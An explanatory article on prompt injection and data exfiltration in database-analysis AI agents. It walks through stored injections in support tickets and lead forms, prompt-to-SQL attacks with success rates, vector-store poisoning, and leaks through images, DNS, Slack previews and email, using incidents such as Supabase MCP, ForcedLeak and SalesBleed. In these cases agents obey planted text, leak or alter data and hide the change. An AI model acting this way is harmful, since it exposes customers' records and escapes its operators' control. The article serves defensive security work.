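# Security of database-analysis agents in inference pipelines: prompt injection, data exfiltration and defences

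## What is a database-analysis agent, and where does it sit in an inference pipeline?

A database-analysis agent, also called a data agent, is software in which a language model answers questions about stored data by writing database queries, running them and reading the results. For example, a manager can type a question in plain English and get back a figure, a chart or a short report. Commercial examples include Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex Agents and conversational analytics in Google's BigQuery data warehouse.

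Database-analysis agents pose a security problem because they read both a company's confidential records and a lot of text written by strangers, such as support requests, reviews and names typed into web forms. If a stranger has phrased some of that text as an instruction, the model may follow it, and confidential data may reach someone unauthorized to see it. Employees can misuse an agent more directly by asking it for records that their own accounts can't open.

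### Basic terms

A database stores records in tables, with one row per record (a payment, say) and one column per kind of detail. People and programs fetch rows with queries, which are written in a language called SQL in most business databases. Every query runs under a login, and the database checks what that login may read or change before running the query. A login that belongs to software rather than a person is called a service account.

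A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text it receives at each step is its context, which consists of the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and whatever other software has added. The model cannot open a database itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this query". Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that works in this loop, choosing one action after another until it has an answer.

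Inference means running a trained model, and an inference pipeline is the chain of components that handles a request in production. For a database-analysis agent, the chain starts at a chat page or a scheduler and continues through context-gathering software, the model, the query tool and the database. It often also includes a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can run code. The last component delivers the answer.

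*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the same assembly as a tuple, Σ = ⟨(M, S), T, D, Π, E⟩. M is the model and S its working state, including the context. T is the tools, D the data, Π the policies on what the agent may do and disclose, and E the environment in which its code and queries run. The notation separates Π from S, but in practice some policies are only text in the context, and the paper describes long sessions in which accumulated query results crowd out the policies.

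### One question, followed through

A hypothetical online shop has three tables. `tickets` holds free text that customers wrote when something went wrong, `customers` holds names and addresses, and `payments` holds amounts, dates and refunds. An agent answers managers' questions and writes a summary every Monday. Desai describes a similar setup in *Getting Started with Snowflake CoWork*, a tutorial on Snowflake's chat application. The reader builds an agent over retail sales and support tickets, gives it a tool for sending email, and finishes by asking for the same summary every Monday morning.

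Suppose a manager asks why refunds rose in October. Software first assembles the context for the model. In *Genie Agents concepts*, Databricks lists the contents of this context for its own product: table and column names with their descriptions, the agent author's instructions and example queries, the chat history, and sample values from selected columns. Because of these sample values, some stored data can reach the model before it runs a query.

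The model then plans. It might decide to count refunds by product and afterwards look at what the buyers complained about. Its first tool call carries a query like this one:

```sql
SELECT product, COUNT(*) AS refunds
FROM payments
WHERE refunded_on >= '2026-10-01'
  AND refunded_on < '2026-11-01'
GROUP BY product
ORDER BY refunds DESC;
```

The database checks the login, runs the query and returns a few dozen rows, which the software adds to the context as text. One jacket stands out, so the model writes another query for the October tickets that mention it. This adds several hundred paragraphs written by members of the public to the context, which also contains the operator's instructions. Another call may run Python code to calculate the share of tickets that mention torn seams. The model then writes its answer or requests more data.

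In *Cortex Agents*, Snowflake describes this loop as planning, using tools, then reflecting and responding, repeated as often as a request needs. Genie's Agent mode similarly drafts a research plan, runs several queries and revises the plan as results come in. Older products stopped after translating one question into one query. Snowflake (2026) now recommends that customers move from Cortex Analyst, its translator, to Cortex Agents, where Cortex Analyst is one of several tools.

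### Four places to put the agent

The same agent can sit at different points in a company's systems, and the people at either end of it change accordingly.

| Placement | Who supplies the text | Who receives the output |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a chat window | The manager who asks, and customers through the rows the agent reads | The manager |
| In a scheduled job | Whoever wrote the standing request, and customers through each week's new rows | Everyone on the mailing list |
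| As a service for other agents | A calling agent, whose context may hold text from anywhere, and customers through the rows | The calling agent, then its users and tools |
| Inside a query, as a function | The analyst who wrote the instruction, and customers one cell at a time | A column or table, and every program that reads it |

Chat is the familiar way to use these agents. Google made BigQuery's version generally available on 30 June 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview*, it cannot write to the database or call remote functions, and it can use only sources that somebody selected for it and that the user has permission to read. Databricks offers chat through Genie One, its interface for business users, and has also put Genie One into Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to the company's release notes, *Notes de version AI/BI et Genie One 2026* (2026), Genie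 One can now build slide decks that store a snapshot of their data, and anyone who can view the deck sees that data even without access to the tables it came from.

In a scheduled job, the agent runs without a user present. Snowflake (2026) has a public preview of automations that re-run a question on fresh data and email the result. Krishnan and Wu (2026), in *Conversational analytics in BigQuery brings trusted agentic reasoning to everyone*, give a Monday-morning business report as an example of what Google's scheduled agents can do. Databricks also lets customers run its coding agent, Genie Code, as a step in a job. Databricks's *Genie Code task for jobs* states that automatic approval is always on and that no one can review an action before the agent takes it. For the shop, this means a ticket that arrives on Saturday can influence a Monday run that no employee is watching.

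Other agents can call a data agent as a service, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and databases. In the server that Databricks describes in *Genie Agent*, the calling agent sends a question in plain language, and Genie writes and runs the SQL on a collection of at most 25 tables and returns the result. The server is read-only and does not pass on conversation history. This limits what the server can do, but the calling agent may be able to do much more. Microsoft's documentation for such servers gives the example of a customer-support agent that searches support tickets, queries billing and customer data through Genie, and runs functions that look up and update accounts. In the opinion article *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, RK (2026) points out that if one model summarises an untrusted document and passes the summary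 to an agent with write access, a stranger has gained influence over that second system without anyone granting it.

The last placement is easy to overlook because it has no visible agent. Databases now have built-in functions that send a cell's text to a language model and return the model's output as a value. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* gives the example of using a function named `AI.CLASSIFY` to sort support tickets into billing, shipping and product quality. Snowflake's *AI_AGG and AI_SUMMARIZE_AGG (General availability)* (2026) suggests using its equivalents to review tickets in bulk. By default, every user in a Snowflake account can call these functions. Such functions don't choose further actions, so the immediate harm a hostile ticket can do is limited to corrupting a label or a summary. But the output stays in the database. In an optional step of Desai's tutorial, one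 function condenses all the support cases into a new table, which the agent can then search. If a planted sentence remains in the condensed text, the agent reads it as part of what looks like the company's own analysis.

### What changes when an agent replaces a fixed program

Before the shop used an agent, a program produced its weekly summary. Somebody wrote five queries, a colleague reviewed them, and the program ran them every Monday under a service account that could read only the columns the queries needed. Whatever a ticket contained, the program only counted it or printed it.

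Nobody knows an agent's queries until the model writes them, so nobody can review them beforehand, and the administrator has to set permissions for questions that managers have not yet thought of. The administrator is therefore always tempted to grant too much access. RK maintains that developers routinely give agents' service accounts more access than the task needs because it is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, but the article gives no figures for how common this is.

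The old program also kept its instructions, which were code, separate from the tickets, which were data. In the agent's context they form one text, and models cannot reliably separate instructions from data by where they came from. As the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

In many deployments, according to Wang and colleagues, the agent reaches the database through one shared account that can read far more than most of its users are allowed to. Every query comes from that account, so the database can't apply its per-user rules. An employee who asks for a harmless-sounding overview of the tables, with sample rows, can get personal records back.

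The big vendors have designed their agents to keep users from reading data they aren't allowed to see. Genie Agents run queries on computing resources provided by the agent's creator, but Databricks applies the data permissions of the person asking, including any row and column restrictions. BigQuery's agent can likewise read only what its user may read. In Cortex Agents, access depends on Snowflake privileges and on what Snowflake calls the execution context of each tool, so an administrator has to check each tool separately. A company that builds its own agent has to set up these access controls itself.

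Checking the user's identity stops employees from using the agent to get access they don't have themselves, but it protects much less against malicious instructions in tickets. If a manager may read `payments`, the agent may read it too while working for that manager, and an attacker who takes control of the agent through a ticket gains the same access.

Security engineers call a place where text or a request passes into a part of the system that acts with more authority than the sender a trust boundary. Along the path of the refund question the shop has four:

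- from the public web form into `tickets`, where anyone may write;
- from the rows of `tickets` into the context, where the text can affect what the model does next;
- from the model to the database, which runs the generated query with the login's full permissions;
- from the context to the outside, through an email, a web request or a link in the answer.

The old program also had the web form and sent a weekly email, but a ticket could not change what the program queried or where the email went.

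### Two adversaries and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text from a web form as part of a query. When the text is stored in a table cell that an agent later reads, the attack is a stored prompt injection. Exfiltration means moving data to someone who is not entitled to it.

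Wang and colleagues, who tested six data agents including Genie Code and BigQuery's, distinguish two kinds of attacker. An outside contributor supplies data that the agent will later read. In the shop, this is any customer who can file a ticket. This attacker has no login, can't choose when the attack happens and normally never sees the agent's answers, so stealing data requires a way to send it to them. An inside user is an employee, or someone who has taken over an employee's account. They can type requests, try again after a refusal and read the replies, so an answer on the screen may already leak data to them.

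In the study's threat model, neither attacker can alter the model, the system's code, its policies or the database software. They can act only through what they type or upload. The two could conspire, but most of the attacks in the study don't require it, because the contributor plants text that an innocent employee later triggers by asking an ordinary question. Besides theft, Wang and colleagues count attacks that make the agent report something false, such as a wrong revenue figure, and attacks that waste computing time.

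Willison considers an agent vulnerable to data theft by an outsider when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The shop's agent has access to private data in `customers` and `payments`, and it reads untrusted content in `tickets`. It can also communicate externally if its email tool can write to outside addresses. In Desai's tutorial, the recipient's address is one of the fields the model fills in, with the current user as the default. Willison points out that data can also leave through any web request, even one that loads an image, or through a link that a user might click.

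Removing one part breaks the combination, but each option has a drawback. An agent with no outward channel can still read a hostile ticket and write a distorted summary, though the payment records stay inside the company. Denying the agent access to private tables protects them, but then it can't answer the refund question. Shutting out untrusted content takes more than blocking access to `tickets`, because customers also typed their own names and delivery notes into `customers`.

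The test misses inside users. An employee who gets an over-privileged agent to reveal colleagues' salaries needs no planted text and no channel to the internet. The test also describes an agent at one moment, and agents gain capabilities over time. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, after which no single vendor can protect them. During October and November 2026, Databricks gave Genie One a sandbox for running code and the ability to email scheduled results to other people in the organisation, and let people who build Genie Agents attach external MCP servers. Snowflake notes that most of the tools in Cortex Agents run entirely inside its platform, while web search and MCP connectors send requests over the public internet. A shop that connected its agent to `tickets` and `payments` in the summer, with no way to send data out, could complete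 the trifecta in the autumn by adding one connector.

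## How can text stored in a database take control of the agent?

In the refund example, the customers' tickets end up in the same context as the operator's instructions and the manager's question. The model predicts each token from all of this text. A sentence in a ticket that is phrased as an order can therefore make a matching tool call more likely, just as the manager's question does.

Developers use tags to separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and tool output, and they train models to treat tool output as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models register these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag a passage had. Because the passages were otherwise the same, the classifier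 could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put real user messages under the tool tag and found that how the text sounded affected the classifier's output far more than the tag did. In all four models they tried, the classifier still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

In another experiment, researchers hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages, varied the wording around it, and ran 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Query results reach a model under the same kind of tag as web pages, so the finding probably applies to databases too. The four models in the tagging test had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

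Ye and colleagues conclude that when models do resist attacks, it is mostly because the attacks resemble those in their training. This resistance is brittle. It also affects legitimate requests, since a model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will do so even when they come from the manager.

Researchers are still working on stronger markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful, but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". *LTBD* (October 2026) proposes adding four trained delimiters around the instructions and the data without changing the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that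 rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL injection happens when a program builds a query by pasting a user's text into it. If the text contains SQL, the database can't tell where the programmer's command ends and the user's entry begins, and it runs both. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, also called prepared statements:

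```sql
SELECT status FROM tickets WHERE ticket_id = ?;
```

The database parses this statement first, which fixes the operation as reading one column of one table and comparing one value. The user's entry arrives separately and can only supply the value for the question mark. If someone types SQL into the form, the database treats it as a ticket number and finds no match.

Each token a model generates depends on its whole context, which includes both the manager's question and the tickets. The model doesn't fix its task before it reads the tickets, so their text can affect what it does next as well as what it reports.

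In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that security professionals who treat prompt injection like SQL injection will choose the wrong defences. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, but inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

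David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that they can fix a model. He advises them to make attacks harder and limit the damage with safeguards outside the model, and says that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. His worry also draws on the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

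Even if models could recognise data perfectly, agents would still often need to act on guidance they find while working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives tool descriptions as an example. In a database, a column comment may explain that amounts are in cents or that a total should exclude cancelled orders, and an agent that ignored the comment would give wrong answers. The agent therefore has to follow some of the text it retrieves, usually without a reliable record of who wrote it.

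### Where the text gets in

Researchers have described five main entry points.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Anyone who can address the agent, including other agents | At the start |
| Table cells | Customers using forms, data suppliers, employees, other software | When a query returns the row, or earlier as a sample value |
| Column comments and other metadata | People allowed to alter tables, and suppliers whose data arrives with descriptions | Usually before the first query |
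| Uploaded files | The person who uploads the file and whoever created it | When the agent opens or converts the file |
| Documents found by similarity search | Anyone whose text enters the search index | When a question resembles the document |

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt injection direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker owns or supplies the material the agent processes. Stored prompt injection is therefore indirect.

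Metadata is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the system. Like Genie, *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), a system for translating questions into queries, gives the model each column's comment and some of its stored values. SIRIUS-SQL includes up to six values per column, some sampled from the database and others found by searching for values relevant to the question. It cuts long sampled values to 40 characters, which leaves an attacker little room in those values.

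Files can contain text that the person uploading them may never see. Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro showed in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* (2025) that instructions hidden in harmless-looking images and documents can make an agent send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A file can also mislead an agent by claiming authority. Wang and colleagues describe a forged policy document that looks newer or more complete than the genuine one. The agent may follow the forgery if the operator has not told it which document takes precedence.

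### A stored injection in the shop

Suppose a customer files a ticket about a torn jacket and includes a sentence addressed to whatever software will summarise it. The web form uses a parameterised query, so the database stores the words as typed without running them as code, and they have no effect until an agent reads them. A firewall in front of the form doesn't stop the attack. Park points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* (2026) that such filters look for code and malformed requests, while this attack arrives as ordinary prose.

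On Monday the manager asks about refunds. The model writes a sensible query for tickets that mention the jacket, and the planted ticket is among the results. The model may then ignore the planted sentence and carry on with the analysis, or it may follow it and leave a product out of the report or run another query on `payments`. If it has an email tool, it may send the result to an address in the ticket. The database allows each query because the login has permission. As Park notes, the audit log shows an agent doing routine work.

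Planted text can contain code or false information as well as direct instructions. Wang and colleagues describe cells that contain fragments of SQL or Python, which the model copies into the code it writes. Other cells contain a false claim about what the current user may see, or a false rule for calculating revenue. Such a rule is hard to screen out because it looks much like a genuine analyst's note.

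An agent that can write to the database can also destroy data. Park describes a test in which a support ticket led an agent to encrypt every email address in a customer table with a key that only the attacker had. The agent used the database's own encryption functions, and the attacker needed no malware.

### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Prompt-to-SQL injection is input that makes a model write a harmful database query. The term comes from *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), the first study devoted to the problem. The study considered five frameworks for connecting models to databases and chose the two most popular, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Two of the others used these to write SQL, and the fifth had few users.

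The researchers built a mock job site with one table of users and another of job postings. They gave its chatbot a database login that could run any kind of statement on any table, which made attacks easier. They tested one version that ran a single query per question and an agent version that could run several. Using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they ran each of seven attacks 20 times in LangChain and also reproduced the attacks in LlamaIndex.

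| What the attacker achieved | How the text reached the model | Single-query version | Agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted tables | Request, default instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Changed records | Request, default instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Read out a whole table | Request, default instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Altered data despite a written ban | Request | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a written ban | Request | 100% | 100% |
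| Falsified the answer to another user | Stored text | 100% | 60% |
| Changed another user's email address | Stored text | Not applicable | 100% |

The first three attacks barely count as attacks, because LangChain's default instructions didn't forbid anything and the model wrote whatever query the user asked for. For the next two, Pedro and colleagues added rules to the instructions, such as a ban on changing data. The rules stopped a direct request to delete a table, but different wording bypassed them every time.

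In the last two attacks, the text was in a job posting and another user asked an ordinary question. The first attack made the chatbot report that there were no jobs. When this failed in the agent version, the chatbot either left out the planted posting or listed it with the rest. The second, and most serious, attack needed two queries. The agent changed a victim's email address, which could let an attacker take over the account through a password reset. It then answered the original question so that nothing seemed wrong.

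The team then tried seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Five could run both versions of the chatbot reliably, and all five were vulnerable to the attacks in the lower part of the table. The email attack only partly worked with PaLM 2 and Llama 2. It changed the address, but then the model revealed the change or got stuck repeating it. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. These models are now outdated and their success rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the weakness remains. Park's 2026 article reports a test of 13 frontier models in which an attack using text hidden in a passport image fully or partly succeeded against models from nearly every vendor.

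The study's test of five real open-source applications may be its most useful part today, because it shows which restrictions worked regardless of what the model did. Two outside analysts had up to three hours each per application, working on local copies. They tried to alter data by request, falsify an answer through stored text, and alter data through stored text. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. A model that the researchers had trained to generate attacks succeeded in 11.

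All five applications had at least one of the vulnerabilities. But Dataherald's own code blocked any query that changed data, so neither of the two attacks on stored data was possible. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so stored text could corrupt its answer but couldn't trigger a second query. Some applications also limited how many characters of a query result the model received, which made it harder to fit in a working attack. The sample was small, and two of the five applications came from the same code repository, so we can't infer from it how common the problem was.

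*Words Become SQL*, a later magazine article by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), calls GPT-4's greater resistance than other models "incidental" and advises developers not to depend on it, since it didn't stop a determined attacker. The article also concedes that public reports of customer databases being destroyed this way are rare, perhaps because companies disclose little and the technology is new. But vulnerability databases list flaws in frameworks that ran model-written SQL with very little filtering.

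Parameterised queries offer only limited help here because they protect a query whose structure a programmer has already written, whereas the agent writes the structure itself. Pedro and colleagues found that traditional tools for cleaning SQL can't flag a harmful query from a model, because it is ordinary SQL. They recommend going back to fixed, parameterised queries where possible, or rewriting each generated query so that it covers only the rows the user may see. Fixed queries restrict what managers can ask, though, and one that returns tickets still puts the customers' words in the agent's context.

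### Summaries and similarity search

For *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* (2025), Park built a test agent called Pandora and connected it to Chinook, a sample database. When Pandora receives a question, a model classifies it, a model writes the SQL, the database runs the query, and a model summarises the result. Park found ways to attack both ends of this process.

In the attack on the query-writing step, a logged-in user wanted employee records. Pandora's instructions prohibited access to them, and a direct request failed. The attacker worked out how the tables were organised, then gave the model invented examples in which the restricted records seemed to belong to that user. The model then wrote the query. The ban existed only as text in the prompt, so other text could override it.

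An attacker took control of the agent as it summarised query results, without talking to it, by planting text in a database field such as feedback or delivery instructions. When a customer-service employee asked for a customer's purchase history, the result included the planted text. Instead of summarising the purchases, the model wrote an email that looked like a notice from the company's IT department and contained a link to a malicious site. The agent had an email function, so it could send this to other employees. The attack didn't require any data to leave the database.

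Park's third attack, vector-store poisoning, concerns similarity search. To find documents by meaning rather than exact words, software converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same with the user's question and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* is the embedding of the stored text. The closer the result is to 1, the better the match. The formula measures whether the text is about the same subject as the question, but it doesn't account for who wrote the text or whether it is true.

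In Park's scenario, a system searches stored documents by title. An attacker submits a document through a feedback form or a comment, with a title close to what other people are likely to ask about. The system computes an embedding for the title and caches it with the content. When a later user asks about something similar, the system retrieves the planted entry and passes it to the summarising model. Choosing the title gives the attacker some influence over when the text appears, which is hard to get by planting a ticket and hoping that a query returns it. One entry can also affect many users, and a cached copy may survive after an administrator deletes the original row.

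Park tested these three attacks on an agent he built himself and gives no success rates. His tests show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would work against a commercial product.

### When an ordinary flaw plants the text

The stored attack worked even though the shop's web form had no SQL injection flaw. Such a flaw can make the attack worse by letting the attacker choose where the planted text is stored. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* (2025) describes one in an MCP server that Anthropic had published for SQLite, a small database engine. The server inserted input directly into SQL statements.

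Trend Micro's example is a support desk where customers file tickets through a web form and an agent handles every ticket marked "open". New tickets might first wait as "pending" while a filter checks them for prompt injection. An attacker submits a ticket whose text contains SQL. Because of the flaw, the database stores the expected ticket and then creates a second record, which the attacker has written in full and marked "open" so that it skips the check. The agent treats this record as an approved ticket, follows the instruction inside and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

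Anthropic had labelled the server a reference implementation not intended for production, and archived the code on 29 May 2025. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope, and no patch was planned. By then developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro thinks many copies are probably in production, but it did not count them.

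A parameterised query would have fixed the SQL flaw. The attacker could not have created a second record or chosen its status, and the attacker's text would have had to pass the filter like any other ticket. But the text would still have been in the database, and the agent would have read it if the filter had missed it.

Planted text can also trigger an old flaw. Park describes a packaged MCP server for PostgreSQL, another database system, that was supposed to allow only read access. Researchers had publicly disclosed a way around this restriction more than a year earlier, but the package still contained the vulnerable code and had been downloaded over 100,000 times. Users were unlikely to trigger the flaw by accident, but a support ticket could describe the necessary SQL, and an agent connected to the server might run it. Trend Micro's researchers reported the problem in January 2026 to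 Docker, which hosted the package, and the package disappeared from Docker's site soon afterwards.

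## By what routes does the data leave?

Planted text can make the shop's agent read `payments`, but an outside attacker gains nothing until the rows reach somewhere the attacker can see them. In published attacks, data has left through the agent's own answer, a database record, a link or image, a DNS lookup, an ordinary tool such as email, or code that the agent ran.

| Route | What it would look like in the shop | What could block it |
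|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | An employee asks for records they may not open, and the agent prints them | The database, if each query runs with that employee's permissions |
| A record the attacker can read | The agent copies payment rows into a reply on the attacker's own ticket | The database or the query tool, by rejecting writes |
| A link or image | The answer includes a picture whose web address contains customer data, and the manager's browser loads it | The chat application, by removing the address; the browser, by loading pictures only from approved sites |
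| A name lookup (DNS) | A computer looks up a web name that contains customer data | The chat application, by removing the address; the DNS server, by answering only for approved names |
| A permitted tool | The agent emails the rows to an address given in the ticket | The email tool, by accepting only fixed recipients; a person who approves each message |
| Code with network access | A Python step uploads the rows | The sandbox, by closing off the network |

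The last column does not list the model because the model may follow a planted instruction. The other components can apply a fixed rule whatever the model does.

### Answers, and records the attacker can read

An inside user can get data out through the agent's answers alone. Running each query with that employee's own permissions keeps the agent from returning data the employee isn't allowed to see, but the shop's Monday summary goes to a whole mailing list, and some recipients may not have the same permissions. An employee can also still infer a secret by combining several permitted answers.

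Outside attackers normally don't see the agent's answer, but they can often see other records in the same database. For example, a customer who files a support ticket can usually read the replies to it. If the agent can write to that thread, it can post stolen data there, where the attacker can read it through the company's support site.

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated a data leak through the MCP server of Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases to developers. Willison described the demonstration on 6 July 2025 in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an instruction for the agent. The agent follows it, reads a private table of integration tokens (credentials for connecting to other services) and adds the contents to the ticket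 as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

The attack worked because text written with the least privileged login controlled software that had the most privileged one. Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, describes three levels of access. The customer's login could only create that customer's own tickets and messages. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no rights to the sensitive tables. The developer's agent used a login called `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each login may see or change.

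A narrower login would have stopped the agent from reading the tokens, and read-only mode would have stopped it from writing them into the ticket. Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode. Willison acknowledged this but still saw an enormous risk in giving an agent even read-only access, and he wanted the documentation to warn about it much more plainly. He also noted that Supabase's server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself.

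Supabase replied on 16 September 2025 in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, saying that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It also disputed that MCP bypassed row-level security, which it said remained fully enforced, although the server in this case ran with higher privileges, so the rules did not restrict the agent's login. Whether the rules were bypassed or did not apply matters to an engineer looking for a bug, but the tokens would have been unprotected either way.

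In its reply, Supabase said it had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and had tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with classifiers that flag dangerous text. It said these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

The remedy was therefore mostly advice. Supabase told developers never to connect agents directly to production data, and to use development databases or anonymised copies instead. It also recommended logging every query and keeping manual approval on for each tool call, but warned that users tire of approving calls and may not see the whole request on screen. Its planned changes included access tokens with narrower permissions and a "production mode" that locks down riskier behaviour. The same article concedes that many people who build software with AI have no separate test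 database and work directly on the production one, which weakens the advice.

### Links and images

Many chat applications display a model's output as formatted text, which can include pictures. To show a picture, the browser requests it from the web address in the output. If that address contains customer data, the browser sends the data to whoever runs the server. The user sees at most a picture, perhaps a broken one. A link works the same way, but somebody normally has to click it.

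According to Zenity, an agent security company, Johann Rehberger demonstrated the image route against Microsoft's Bing agent on 18 June 2023. On 11 June 2025, the research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Researchers call such attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click anything.

One defence is a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load a page's material. In ForcedLeak, the data left through a site on that list.

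ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, let an attacker extract sensitive data about sales leads through a request for an image. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer and sales records. Noma Security found the flaw and reported it on 28 July 2025. The attack started with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns entries in a public web form into sales leads (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker put an instruction in the form's description field, where it stayed until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. The agent had access to other sales records, so it could carry out the employee's request and then collect the data for the attacker.

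The browser policy should have blocked that request. The browser applied its rule correctly, but nobody had checked who owned a Salesforce-related domain that was still on the allowlist. The domain's registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5.

Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing an allowlist called Trusted URLs on the output of its agents. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, dates the enforcement to 8 September and Noma's publication to 25 September. Salesforce presented the allowlist as an extra layer to stop data escaping after a successful prompt injection, and did not claim to have stopped the injection. Strangers could still send text to the agent through the form, and any hostile leads already in the database remained. The Hacker News reported that customers were therefore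 also advised to search their existing leads for unusual instructions.

### Name lookups

To connect to a website, a computer first looks up the numerical address for the site's name through the domain name system (DNS). Servers pass the query along until it reaches one responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can run that server and see every name looked up under it. Data included in the name therefore reaches the attacker even if the computer never connects to the website. A network that blocks web traffic may still allow these lookups because most software needs them to work.

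In SalesBleed, a second set of Agentforce flaws, the data left through DNS. Zenity's research team reported the flaws to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September. The entry point was again the Web-to-Lead form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, writes that the attacker never had to log in to the target's Salesforce system. The company's own employees started the attack when they asked the agent to handle the lead.

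The agent had more access than this task required. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, an article on a Japanese security news site, that the agent in Zenity's test environment could read the accounts table as well as the leads table. Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but the instruction could have targeted any data within reach of the agent's query tool. The planted lead also stayed in the database, so each new question about it could trigger the attack again.

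Trusted URLs, the fix for ForcedLeak, was supposed to remove the attacker's address from the agent's output. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, explains that the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. Evidently an address could pass the filter and still work when other software used it. A text filter has this weakness whenever it parses an address differently from the program that opens it.

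In press accounts, Poireault calls the last step DNS-based, while Antipov describes a browser requesting an image from the attacker's server. Both can be true, because a browser has to look up the name in an image's address before it can request the image. Antipov adds that after the data had already left, Agentforce could tell the user that security policy had blocked the content, so employees may not notice the attack. To prevent the leak, the check has to finish before the browser loads anything.

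Zenity found that data can also leave through Slack, the workplace messaging service, which automatically opens links to create previews. A link in a message was enough to send the data without anyone clicking it. An allowlist in the employee's browser can't stop the request because Slack makes it. To block it, the agent's software has to remove the link before posting the message, or Slack has to be set to not generate a preview.

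Salesforce fixed the URL bypass on 18 August, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. A separate flaw, which took longer to fix, let the agent reply in Slack threads without asking the user or clearly showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could therefore use the agent to send phishing messages that seemed to come from a trusted internal source. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that messages identified who had prompted them, and on 21 September that users had to approve them by default.

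Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both vendors issued patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak had targeted. Like EchoLeak, they used emails to get instructions to the assistant. Two vendors have thus faced a new leak after patching an earlier one, which suggests that closing routes one at a time leaves others open.

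### Permitted tools and code

Some attacks need no flaw in a filter because the agent already has a tool for sending data. In Trend Micro's example of a support desk, the agent emailed the customer file to the attacker. The mail server can't detect the theft because the message comes from an authorised account and has a valid recipient.

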